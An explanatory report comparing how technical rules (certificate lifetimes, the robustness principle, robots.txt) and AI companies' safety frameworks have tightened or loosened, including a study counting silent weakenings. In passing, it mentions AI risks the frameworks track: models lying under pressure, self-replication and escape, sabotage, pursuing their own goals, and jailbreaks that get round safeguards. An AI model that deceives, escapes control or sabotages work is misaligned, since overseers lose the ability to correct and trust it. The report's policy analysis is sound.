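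### Web certificates: a guideline that browsers enforce

A secure website sends a visitor's browser a certificate, a file in which a company called an issuer, or certificate authority, confirms that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that web address. The site keeps a matching private key secret. Anyone who steals the private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires or browsers detect that the issuer has revoked it.

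Certificate issuers and browser makers write the rules for certificates through a voluntary association, the CA/Browser Forum. Browser makers require issuers to follow those rules to join the list of issuers that their browsers trust. If an issuer is removed from the list, visitors to its customers' sites see a security warning, so its certificates are of little use to those customers. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established issuer that had repeatedly failed to follow the rules.

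Browser makers have used the same power to change the rules. Certificate issuers voted down a proposal in the CA/Browser Forum (2019) that would have made sites renew their certificates about once a year. In 2020 Apple announced that its browser would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days, and this became the industry-wide limit.

Nobody voted against the next reduction. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which Apple also proposed, passed with 25 issuers in favour and five abstaining, and all four participating browser makers supported it. Some issuers may have found the arguments convincing. Others may have remembered what happened after they voted no. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the dates:

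| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Cut in the longest exposure since the 398-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 50% |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 75% |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 88% |

The last column assumes the worst case, in which a thief steals the private key on the day the certificate starts and nobody notices. The thief could once use the key for 398 days but will in future have only 47, a reduction of 88%. This holds only if the site creates a new key each time it renews the certificate, because the thief can keep using the old key if the site reuses it.

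The ballot also cuts how long issuers can reuse evidence that a customer controls a web address, from 398 days to 10. Under the old limits, an issuer could use a 398-day-old check to issue a certificate that lasted another 398 days, so the evidence could be 796 days old when the certificate expired. In 2029 the maximum will be 57 days, 93% less than before.

Apple and its supporters argued that a certificate is accurate when issued but becomes less so as web addresses change hands. Issuers can revoke outdated certificates, but browsers have to look up whether they have done so, and the lookups are slow and often fail. The ballot cites recent research on the danger of outdated certificates, but it also states that the value of shorter lifetimes "remains largely the same" as in earlier proposals, so the estimate of the risk had not changed much. Renewal had probably become easier, because software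 can now replace certificates automatically.

TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer that abstained, thought a 47-day limit was too drastic. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes TWCA's warning that sites which fail to automate renewal might give up encryption. This worry is reasonable because browsers show only a mild warning for an unencrypted site. The limit is being shortened gradually, so any move away from encryption should be visible before the limit reaches 47 days, and the ballot leaves room to change the plan.

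In this case, both the written rules and actual practice became stricter. Compliance with the lifetime limit is easy to measure because a browser can read a certificate's dates and reject it immediately. The same rulebook requires issuers to revoke certain faulty certificates within 24 hours, but according to the ballot, they don't do so consistently. Issuers follow the lifetime limit more reliably, apparently because a browser can enforce it alone, while revocation depends on several parties acting in time.

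Automatic checks can miss some violations. According to the 2019 proposal, issuers had several times backdated certificates to get round new rules. A browser also can't detect whether a site has reused its key or whether the issuer checked the customer properly.

### "Be liberal in what you accept"

The 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept, a rule known as the robustness principle. The reason was that two careful people might read the same specification differently. A 1996 restatement went further and told programmers to "tolerate faulty input from the network". In the early years the principle helped imperfect programs communicate, and many engineers credit it with part of the internet's success.

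RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), withdrew much of the advice. Thomson and Schinazi argue that tolerating faulty messages gradually ruins a protocol (the set of rules by which programs exchange messages). If a programmer releases software that sends slightly faulty messages and other programs accept them, the programmer never learns of the fault. Once the software is popular, every new program has to accept the faulty messages too, and the mistake becomes an unwritten part of the standard. The process resembles Vaughan's normalization of deviance.

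One example comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. A browser opens a connection with a message that can include optional items in any order. Some widely used servers closed the connection if the last item was empty, although the standard allowed it. Browser makers couldn't fix other people's servers, so they had to make sure the last item was never empty.

Thomson and Schinazi write that the way most programs treat faulty messages tends to last. If most reject them, a new program has to correct its errors before it can connect to others, and if most accept them, a new program has to accept them too. Thomson and Schinazi therefore recommend "virtuous intolerance", which means refusing a faulty message and sending back a clear error so that somebody fixes the cause. HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's main protocol, lets a program refuse a connection with inadequate security,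 and they report that this improved security across the web.

Thomson and Schinazi first circulated the argument under the name "postel-was-wrong", according to the record of their drafts. The name refers to Jon Postel, who edited the 1980 specification. In the milder final version, they write that programs should still survive other people's bugs and attacks, and that the new advice may not suit devices that nobody can update. The Internet Architecture Board, the IETF's senior technical committee, approved the document broadly but not unanimously, because some engineers doubted that it applied as widely as the text implied. The document is informational, so it sets no requirements.

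One of their examples shows that strictness can fail too. Networks use a protocol called BGP to tell each other which addresses they can reach. The standard required a router to reset its whole connection with a neighbour after receiving one invalid update, which could cut off many good routes. Many operators ignored the requirement and dropped only the affected route. Experience had shown that this was a better way to handle the problem, so in 2015 the IETF loosened the standard to match, with precise instructions for each kind of error.

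The written advice on robustness has clearly become stricter because of experience with deployed software. It is uncertain how far practice followed. Thomson and Schinazi rely on individual cases rather than a count of tolerant programs or live trials like those that preceded the larger starting window in TCP. Tolerance is hard to observe in ordinary traffic because it shows only when a program receives a faulty message.

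### Why two rules hardened and two did not

| Rule | Text | Practice | What happens if someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Almost unchanged | Apparently looser for pages fetched on a user's behalf; mixed for other crawlers | Usually nothing |
| BCP 38 | Little changed | About a quarter of tested networks still allow some forgery | Other networks suffer the attacks |
| Certificate lifetimes | Harder | Harder | Browsers reject the certificate |
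| Robustness principle | Harder | Stricter in some newer protocols, otherwise unmeasured | Strict programs refuse the faulty message |

With both certificates and strict protocols, the other party can refuse to connect. A browser, for example, can reject a certificate that lasts too long. But a website can't block a crawler that it mistakes for a person, and the victim of a flood of replies often can't tell which network the attack came from. The strength of the technical case doesn't explain the difference in compliance. Engineers have had good reasons to filter forged addresses since 2000, but about a quarter of the tested networks still don't do it fully.

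Refusal also works only if the party refusing is too important to lose. If a small browser rejected certificates that all the others accepted, its users would switch to another browser. Apple could set a limit by itself because few websites would accept losing every visitor with an iPhone. Thomson and Schinazi similarly argue that strict implementations of a protocol have to be common enough that new implementations are likely to interact with one.

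The burden of complying is a rival explanation. Automatic renewal made short certificate lifetimes easy to adopt, whereas an AI company that obeys robots.txt loses material its customers want. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of this burden from that of the power to refuse. However, certificate issuers voted against a limit of about a year in 2019 and accepted it once Apple forced them to, which favours the power to refuse as the explanation.

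Websites are now trying to gain the same power over crawlers. Many already route their traffic through large intermediary networks, which can block bots before they reach the site. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove*, one such network now blocks AI agents by default on pages with advertisements if the site is new to the network. Liu and colleagues found that this kind of blocking protects sites better than robots.txt, although it misses some crawlers and can't prevent Google or Meta from using pages for training.

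Blocking also gives a bot's owner a reason to disguise it. A retailer won a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent in a dispute over the developer's decision not to identify it as an AI, but a US federal appeals court lifted the injunction in August 2026. Engineers have proposed that bots sign their requests cryptographically, and Chen and colleagues argue that any enforceable limit on AI fetchers will first need something like this. A site could then verify which company had sent a bot and refuse unsigned bots, but it would still have to distinguish those from human visitors.

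## AI company safety frameworks: what changed from version to version

AI companies write and revise their own safety frameworks, whereas browser makers can force certificate issuers to accept a stricter rule. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated official propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company. Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and it keeps the old ones online.

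| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training or delay release | Use interim measures, or else withdraw the model, delete it or pause training | Delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Competitors with weaker safeguards | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards | Anthropic need not adopt the strongest safeguards unless competitors do or it has a clear lead |
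| Regular assessment | Tests every three months | Tests every six months | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Safeguards for later models | Define each level before training models at the level below | Promise dropped in 2.1 | Mostly recommendations to the whole industry |
| Outside review | No regular review | Yearly check that the company followed its procedures | The same, plus review of some Risk Reports |

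### The 2023 promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) modelled its first policy on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use, which grade precautions much as P1 to P4 do. It called its grades AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and placed its models at the time at ASL-2 because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but not enough to cause one. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

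The company promised in bold type to stop making its models more capable, hold back new ones, or both, whenever its safety measures fell behind. It also promised to test for the next level's abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts improvements in training methods as well as computing power. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. For example, if the dangerous level were 600 units, the warning level would be 100. A model with 99 units would pass, but its next test would come by 396 units, before it reached the dangerous level.

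If a test gave a warning and the ASL-3 security measures weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test was too conservative. If it was, the company could write a better test, update the policy and resume training. Otherwise, training would stay paused until the measures were ready. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, the company might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

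Anthropic described the promise in similar terms elsewhere. When it announced the policy, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, it called the policy a series of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting".

### More flexibility in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, gave the company an alternative to pausing. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve quicker or simpler interim measures that "provide the same level of assurance", such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping it on an isolated network. If no such measures were available, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights,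 the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place.

The promise to pause therefore remained in a narrower form. Interim measures that really matched ASL-3 would leave the risk no higher than before, but the two officials decided whether the measures matched and only had to share their plan with the board and the trust.

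Anthropic also doubled the testing interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had led its teams to test often rather than well. Anthropic (2026) adds in its log of updates that its last tests under the old policy finished three days late and that the delay improved them. This is some evidence about how well a safeguard works, and rushed tests probably do miss things. But the company was judging its own missed deadline, and it didn't weigh the benefit against the abilities a model might gain in the extra three months.

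The most important change in version 2.0 was in a footnote, which said Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer posed a serious risk to the world by passing, or being about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. The justification was that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. Anthropic had rejected almost exactly this reasoning in 2023. If it did lower the safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's change log lists eleven notable changes, including the longer interval, but omits the competitor footnote and the interim measures.

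Version 2.0 was stricter in other ways. It added a threshold for models that could automate AI research, a yearly outside check of the company's procedures, and a ban on contracts that would stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. It also shifted the burden of proof to Anthropic, which now had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold, and to treat the model as dangerous if the company couldn't show this.

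Under version 2.0 of Anthropic's RSP, early signs that a model could replicate itself no longer triggered ASL-3 safeguards automatically. Anthropic had concluded that this ability didn't require them at the threshold it had originally set. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the new version, points out that the company also replaced "containment" with "security", which covers people stealing a model but not a model escaping by itself. The commentary concedes that the old ASL-3 rules hardly dealt with escape either.

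In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's framework added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. It also dropped the promise to define each safety level before building models at the level below. The company reasoned that dangerous abilities don't appear in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, the same month Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through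 a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model anyway.

This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic cited no new finding, and it relaxed the standard just as the company had to start meeting it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

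### Version 3.0 drops the unilateral pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole text of its policy. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a strong argument that neither a hostile state nor a malicious employee, including the chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research, log and monitor all critical development work, and publish what it finds. It writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

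It does promise to keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones, whatever competitors do. It also took on new duties:

- Risk Reports assess the company's public models and its riskier internal ones. Anthropic must explain in them why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.
- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that the company grades itself on in public. It calls these goals "not hard commitments".
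- An outside reviewer must assess a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that other researchers couldn't judge the conclusions.

Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that one of Anthropic's models was approaching. Under version 2.2, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to develop a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out this level of ability. It concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached it, but published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, explains that the new policy has a single, higher threshold for AI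 research and no longer commits the company to making such a case. The paper also notes that radiological and nuclear risks disappeared from the policy without explanation.

Anthropic's change log describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an announcement, Anthropic (2026), which discusses the reasons at length but never uses the word "pause". Readers have to open the policy itself to learn that the company once promised safeguards regardless of what its competitors did and has since dropped that promise.

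### When version 3 still requires a delay

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out when Anthropic must still delay a model. The requirement applies only to "highly capable" models, a term that at first meant any model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| The model is not highly capable, even if it could help someone build a biological weapon | No, but the company must keep at least its ASL-3 protections |
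| The model is highly capable, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Yes, until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead |
| The model is highly capable, and there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Yes, until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
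| The model is highly capable, and a close competitor's safeguards are weak or unknown | No |

The last situation seems most likely, because companies keep their unreleased models and much of their security secret. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If it goes ahead largely because competitors' models are dangerous too, it must explain this in a Risk Report, and both the board and the trust must approve the report.

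Under a separate provision, if a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it but does not promise a delay.

In the repeated two-firm game, each firm keeps a rule until it sees the other drop it. Under version 3, Anthropic does nearly the reverse and adopts the strongest safeguards only after seeing that its competitors have. If several companies at a similar level all adopted this policy, each could wait for the others without violating it. The rule for a clear leader prevents this only while one company is clearly ahead.

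### Four more revisions by July 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next five months. It presented version 3.1 mostly as a clarification, for example that it is free to pause even when the appendix doesn't require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer, but this is an intention that nobody could show Anthropic had broken.

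The definition of "highly capable" changed more than once. By version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in methods, for a total gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

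The company must now compare the doubled rate with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. This is a higher bar than the 2018–2024 average if the fastest period was quicker than average. Version 3.4 also covers the case where progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the overall pace hasn't increased. Anthropic may be right that such a trend needn't accelerate, but the delay rules could apply later than under a definition based on how much work AI is doing. The replacement test, however, can apply even when the overall pace is steady.

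The threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons also moved in both directions. Version 3.0 applied to models that could "significantly help" a skilled team cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. Version 3.3 applies to models that could take the place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need. That is probably a higher level of ability, but the damage required is lower, comparable to that of Covid-19. Zhu's method would count this change as a weakening and flag it as mixed.

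Oversight became stricter in April, when version 3.2 let the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewer. In July, version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public report. However, Anthropic now has to give the full report to only 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. The rest of those staff still receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributed this change to its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

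In a smaller change, version 3.4 requires only comprehensive internal feedback on each Risk Report, whereas version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to criticise it. The log entry for version 3.1 lists a change to "how we use internal feedback" without details.

### Anthropic's reasons

The first of Anthropic's three main reasons for version 3.0 was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue the risk was low, but passing didn't prove the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and better models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but uncertain results persuaded few people.

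Governments had also begun to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety, so the regulation that Anthropic had hoped for wasn't coming soon. Finally, the company doubted that it could meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

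By the definitions used here, dropping the pause was mainly a pressure-led change, made in anticipation of what rivals would do. Anthropic argues that if it stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research, though it concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It doesn't cite any finding that advanced models are less dangerous than it thought in 2023. It did learn that testing, one of its safeguards, is difficult, so the change is also partly evidence-led. But being unable to tell whether a model is dangerous is usually a reason for more caution, and Anthropic did apply its ASL-3 safeguards on those grounds.

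### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, joined Anthropic after it had made the original promise. He argues that a company may bind itself to the wrong commitments if it knows too little to choose them well. He also thinks the old policy gave staff a strong reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could mean stopping work for years.

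Critics replied that people had relied on the promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, collects their evidence. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees told him that the policy bound them, like the ropes that kept Ulysses from giving in to the Sirens. In a public exchange, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had rebuked someone for expressing doubt about when the company would pause, and called the conditions "very clear". After version 3.0, Hubinger explained that he had only meant that the policy set clear conditions, not that they would never change.

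The 2023 text supports the critics on one point, since the promise didn't depend on what competitors did. The footnote ruled out that excuse, and the emergency exception was narrow. But the text also supports Hubinger, because Anthropic reserved the right to update the policy and so could revoke the promise. Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be "incremental", but removing the central commitment was a much larger change. From October 2024 the promise was also conditional on competitors, though many supporters don't seem to have noticed. Williams and Freund, who call the 2024 footnote an "escape clause", write that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its promise was binding.

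Many of the critics don't think Anthropic should have kept its word regardless of the consequences. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but wants it held accountable for making the promise. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for admitting the change before it had to act on it. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, conceded that "we misjudged what the environment would look like" and argued that the new commitments to transparency still had some force.

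Anthropic still has some commitments, although Mowshowitz writes that none remain. It promises to keep its ASL-3 protections and publish Risk Reports. It also promises that, if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue that the risk is contained. But Mowshowitz is right that almost nothing now obliges it to stop at the lower thresholds.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later warmed to it. They compare three options Anthropic had: keeping its promise and falling behind, keeping it and then using the escape clause, or openly dropping it and replacing it. They prefer the last, partly because the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little risk even when it wasn't. They also stress that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in use.

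They still worry that publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable while releasing the model anyway would not warn the world as credibly as a pause, which would have required a sacrifice. They also worry that some people who took the old promise as binding have lost trust in the company and may doubt that it will keep its new commitments, and that other companies might copy the retreat without copying the Risk Reports. They argue that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation, and that it could also have made unconditional promises that are easy to keep, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

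Their preference for honesty depends on the assumption that Anthropic would never have paused. Even if so, the threat of a pause may have been useful. Anthropic says the old policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests, because staff treated the safeguards as requirements for a launch. Missing a Roadmap goal would embarrass the company but wouldn't delay a product. By April 2, 2026, Anthropic had met two of its Roadmap goals, launching some security research projects and finishing an internal report. These goals are too easy to show whether the Roadmap can replace the old requirement.

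### OpenAI's competitor clause

In its first framework, published as a beta in December 2023, OpenAI scored its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (OpenAI, 2023). It would release a model only if every score was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would develop one further only if every score was high or lower with them.

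Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only the High and Critical levels and tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for reducing risks sufficiently. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, finds the new structure more sensible and welcomes its attention to misaligned models inside the company, a topic the beta covered in one sentence. But the commentary argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI rarely specifies how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

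Version 2 also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to a competitor. This provision and the one in Anthropic's version 2.0 both rest on the idea that a company's restraint does less good when another developer has a dangerous model, but they attach different conditions.

| | Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | OpenAI, version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What the competitor has done | Passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards |
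| Proof | Not specified | OpenAI must rigorously confirm it |
| Effect on risk | Anthropic's added risk would be small | The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm |
| Minimum safeguards | Not specified | Must stay more protective than the competitor's |
| Openness | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation | Announce the change publicly |

OpenAI's conditions are mostly stricter, and it can't act merely because it expects a competitor to be careless. The minimum safeguards could still be very low, because if a competitor released a dangerous model with none, almost any precaution would be more protective. The main constraint would then be the requirement not to increase the overall risk, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that requirement. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news report,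 attributes the clause to commercial pressure to release models quickly.

OpenAI said it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because the framework covers only severe harms of a specific kind, and the risks of persuasion "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It planned to handle them through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the beta's Critical level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model could plainly cause severe harm, so OpenAI's argument works better for the milder forms of persuasion that exist today. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with new laws, includes "harmful manipulation" among its risks, although OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

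In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It promised that month to revise the framework but does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Three other companies replaced a number or a prohibition with something more open to judgement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research. One version gave "2x" as a guide to what "substantially" meant, and a later version left the number out. This gave the company more of the decision, because an outsider with data on AI progress could have argued that the pace had doubled. Anthropic's experience partly justifies the change. It kept a doubling in its own threshold,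 had to revise the definition twice in four months, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Google DeepMind has also made its framework stricter. In September 2025, the company added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework.

Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, did not allow the company to release a model that reached its "high" risk level. A later version allows Meta to deploy such a model with mitigations. The practical difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the first version already required Meta to look for ways to reduce the risk to "moderate", at which point it could release the model. But the default has changed from withholding the model unless safeguards lower its rating to allowing its release with safeguards.

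xAI had set a numerical limit on dishonesty. In August 2025 its framework required that a model lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The company later replaced this limit with a qualitative criterion. The old limit was lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have met it, and a demanding qualitative standard could be safer. Still, anyone with access to the model could have run the test and shown that xAI had missed its target. A qualitative criterion gives outsiders no such check.

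## Studies that count and score changes in AI frameworks

Most large revisions of AI safety frameworks loosen some commitments and tighten others, so selected clauses can support almost any account of how the frameworks have changed. Zhu tried to count every change by collecting 43 versions of twelve companies' frameworks, along with whatever each company had published about its revisions, and tracing 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions. The pairs come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver.

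### How Zhu coded a revision

A sentence counts as a commitment if its subject is the company and it contains a word such as "will", "aim" or "may". Descriptions of current practice also count, so "we test every model" is as firm as "we will test every model". Statements about the dangers of AI in general don't count.

For each commitment, Zhu looked in the next version for the passage that dealt with the same matter, ignoring new numbering and wording. The commitment could be retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated to a companion document or a list of recommendations. Anything in the new version without a predecessor was an addition. Zhu then checked whether the company's own account of the revision revealed each material change. Three examples show how this worked:

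| Change | Company's account | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Meta may deploy a "high"-risk model with mitigations, having once promised not to release it | The change log gives the old rule and the new one | Weakened (mixed), announced |
| Microsoft discusses how to improve its framework every twelve months, no longer every six | The change log mentions "adjusting the update cadence" | Weakened, partially announced |
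| OpenAI makes outside testing discretionary, having promised continued access for researchers and governments | None of the twelve items in the change log mentions it | Weakened, silent |

### The silent revision rate

Zhu's main measure is the share of material changes that a company's account fails to identify. Let *M* be the number of material changes, *S* the number that are silent and *P* the number that are partially announced. Then:

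- strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*
- lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of the changes. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 (30%) were silent and 134 (34%) were partially announced. The lenient rate counts only the silent changes and is 30%, while the strict rate also counts the partially announced ones and is 64%. For a partially announced change, a reader would learn roughly which part of the framework had changed but would have to compare the two versions to find out how.

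The strict rate ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86% for Microsoft's. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so they have no rate. Counting all 88 of xAI's material changes as unidentified would raise the strict rate to 71%. Zhu also left out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked. Including them would lower the rate, although a redline doesn't show which edits matter. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, all five material changes were marked, but Anthropic's prose summaries failed to identify two of them.

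The rate also depends on how finely Zhu divides the text. If a company writes only that it has "simplified" its safeguards, and Zhu finds three commitments about safeguards, that one line counts as three unidentified changes. When Zhu grouped the changes by section and counted a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

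Longer explanations were not clearly better. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and left 67% of the changes unidentified, whereas Google DeepMind's 358-word list left 48%. Zhu suggests that listing more separate items helps, and the strict rate tended to be lower for companies that listed more (a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). But the correlation almost vanishes, to −0.13, when the number of items is divided by the number of changes they had to cover, and eight revisions are too few to settle the question.

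Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version number. Most of the differences were trivial, but by late March 2025 Meta had narrowed its framework in this way to cover only models that exceed the abilities of existing ones, and no longer those that match them.

### Did the frameworks get weaker?

The earlier versions contained 536 commitments, and 306 of them changed materially. Zhu coded 230 of those changes, or 75%, as weakened, removed or relocated. Weakenings made up most of the changes in nine of the twelve revisions. Anthropic's two largest revisions accounted for more than a third of the 306 changes, but the share coded as weakened, removed or relocated is still 67% without Anthropic.

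The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments because they had no earlier version to compare with. That is reasonable for measuring what happened to existing promises, but it describes whole frameworks less well, since a company that adds a duty to publish risk reports has made its framework stricter in that respect. If every addition counts as hardening, the weakening share falls to 230 of 479, or 48%.

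The result also depends on Zhu's rule of counting mixed changes as weakenings, because 54 of the changes were mixed. The table shows how much these two choices affect it.

| Method of counting | Weakenings | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu's main figure | 230 | 306 | 75% |
| Leave out mixed changes | 177 | 252 | 70% |
| Treat mixed changes as strengthening | 177 | 306 | 58% |
| Treat additions as strengthening | 230 | 479 | 48% |
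| Treat both as strengthening | 177 | 479 | 37% |

The last row is too generous, because many mixed changes probably weakened the commitment overall. Meta's 2026 revision accounts for 57 of the 173 additions, and without Meta the 48% becomes 55%. Zhu's data strongly support the claim that companies usually loosened an existing promise when they changed it, but they don't show that the frameworks as a whole became looser.

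Counting changes can't show how much a framework has weakened or strengthened overall, because it gives every commitment the same weight. Microsoft's decision to discuss its framework once a year counts as one weakening, and so does Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause training until security was ready. If a company dropped its only promise to withhold a dangerous model and added three promises to hold meetings, 75% of its changes would count as strengthening. Counts also leave out the reasons for changes. The NIH loosened most of its rules for E. coli K-12 and was probably right to, so a high share of weakenings doesn't show whether they were due to evidence or pressure.

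### Do companies hide the changes that look bad?

On the strict reading, companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. If direction made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.74). Companies were about as likely to mention the general subject of a weakening as of a strengthening, but they were less likely to make clear what had changed when the change was a weakening.

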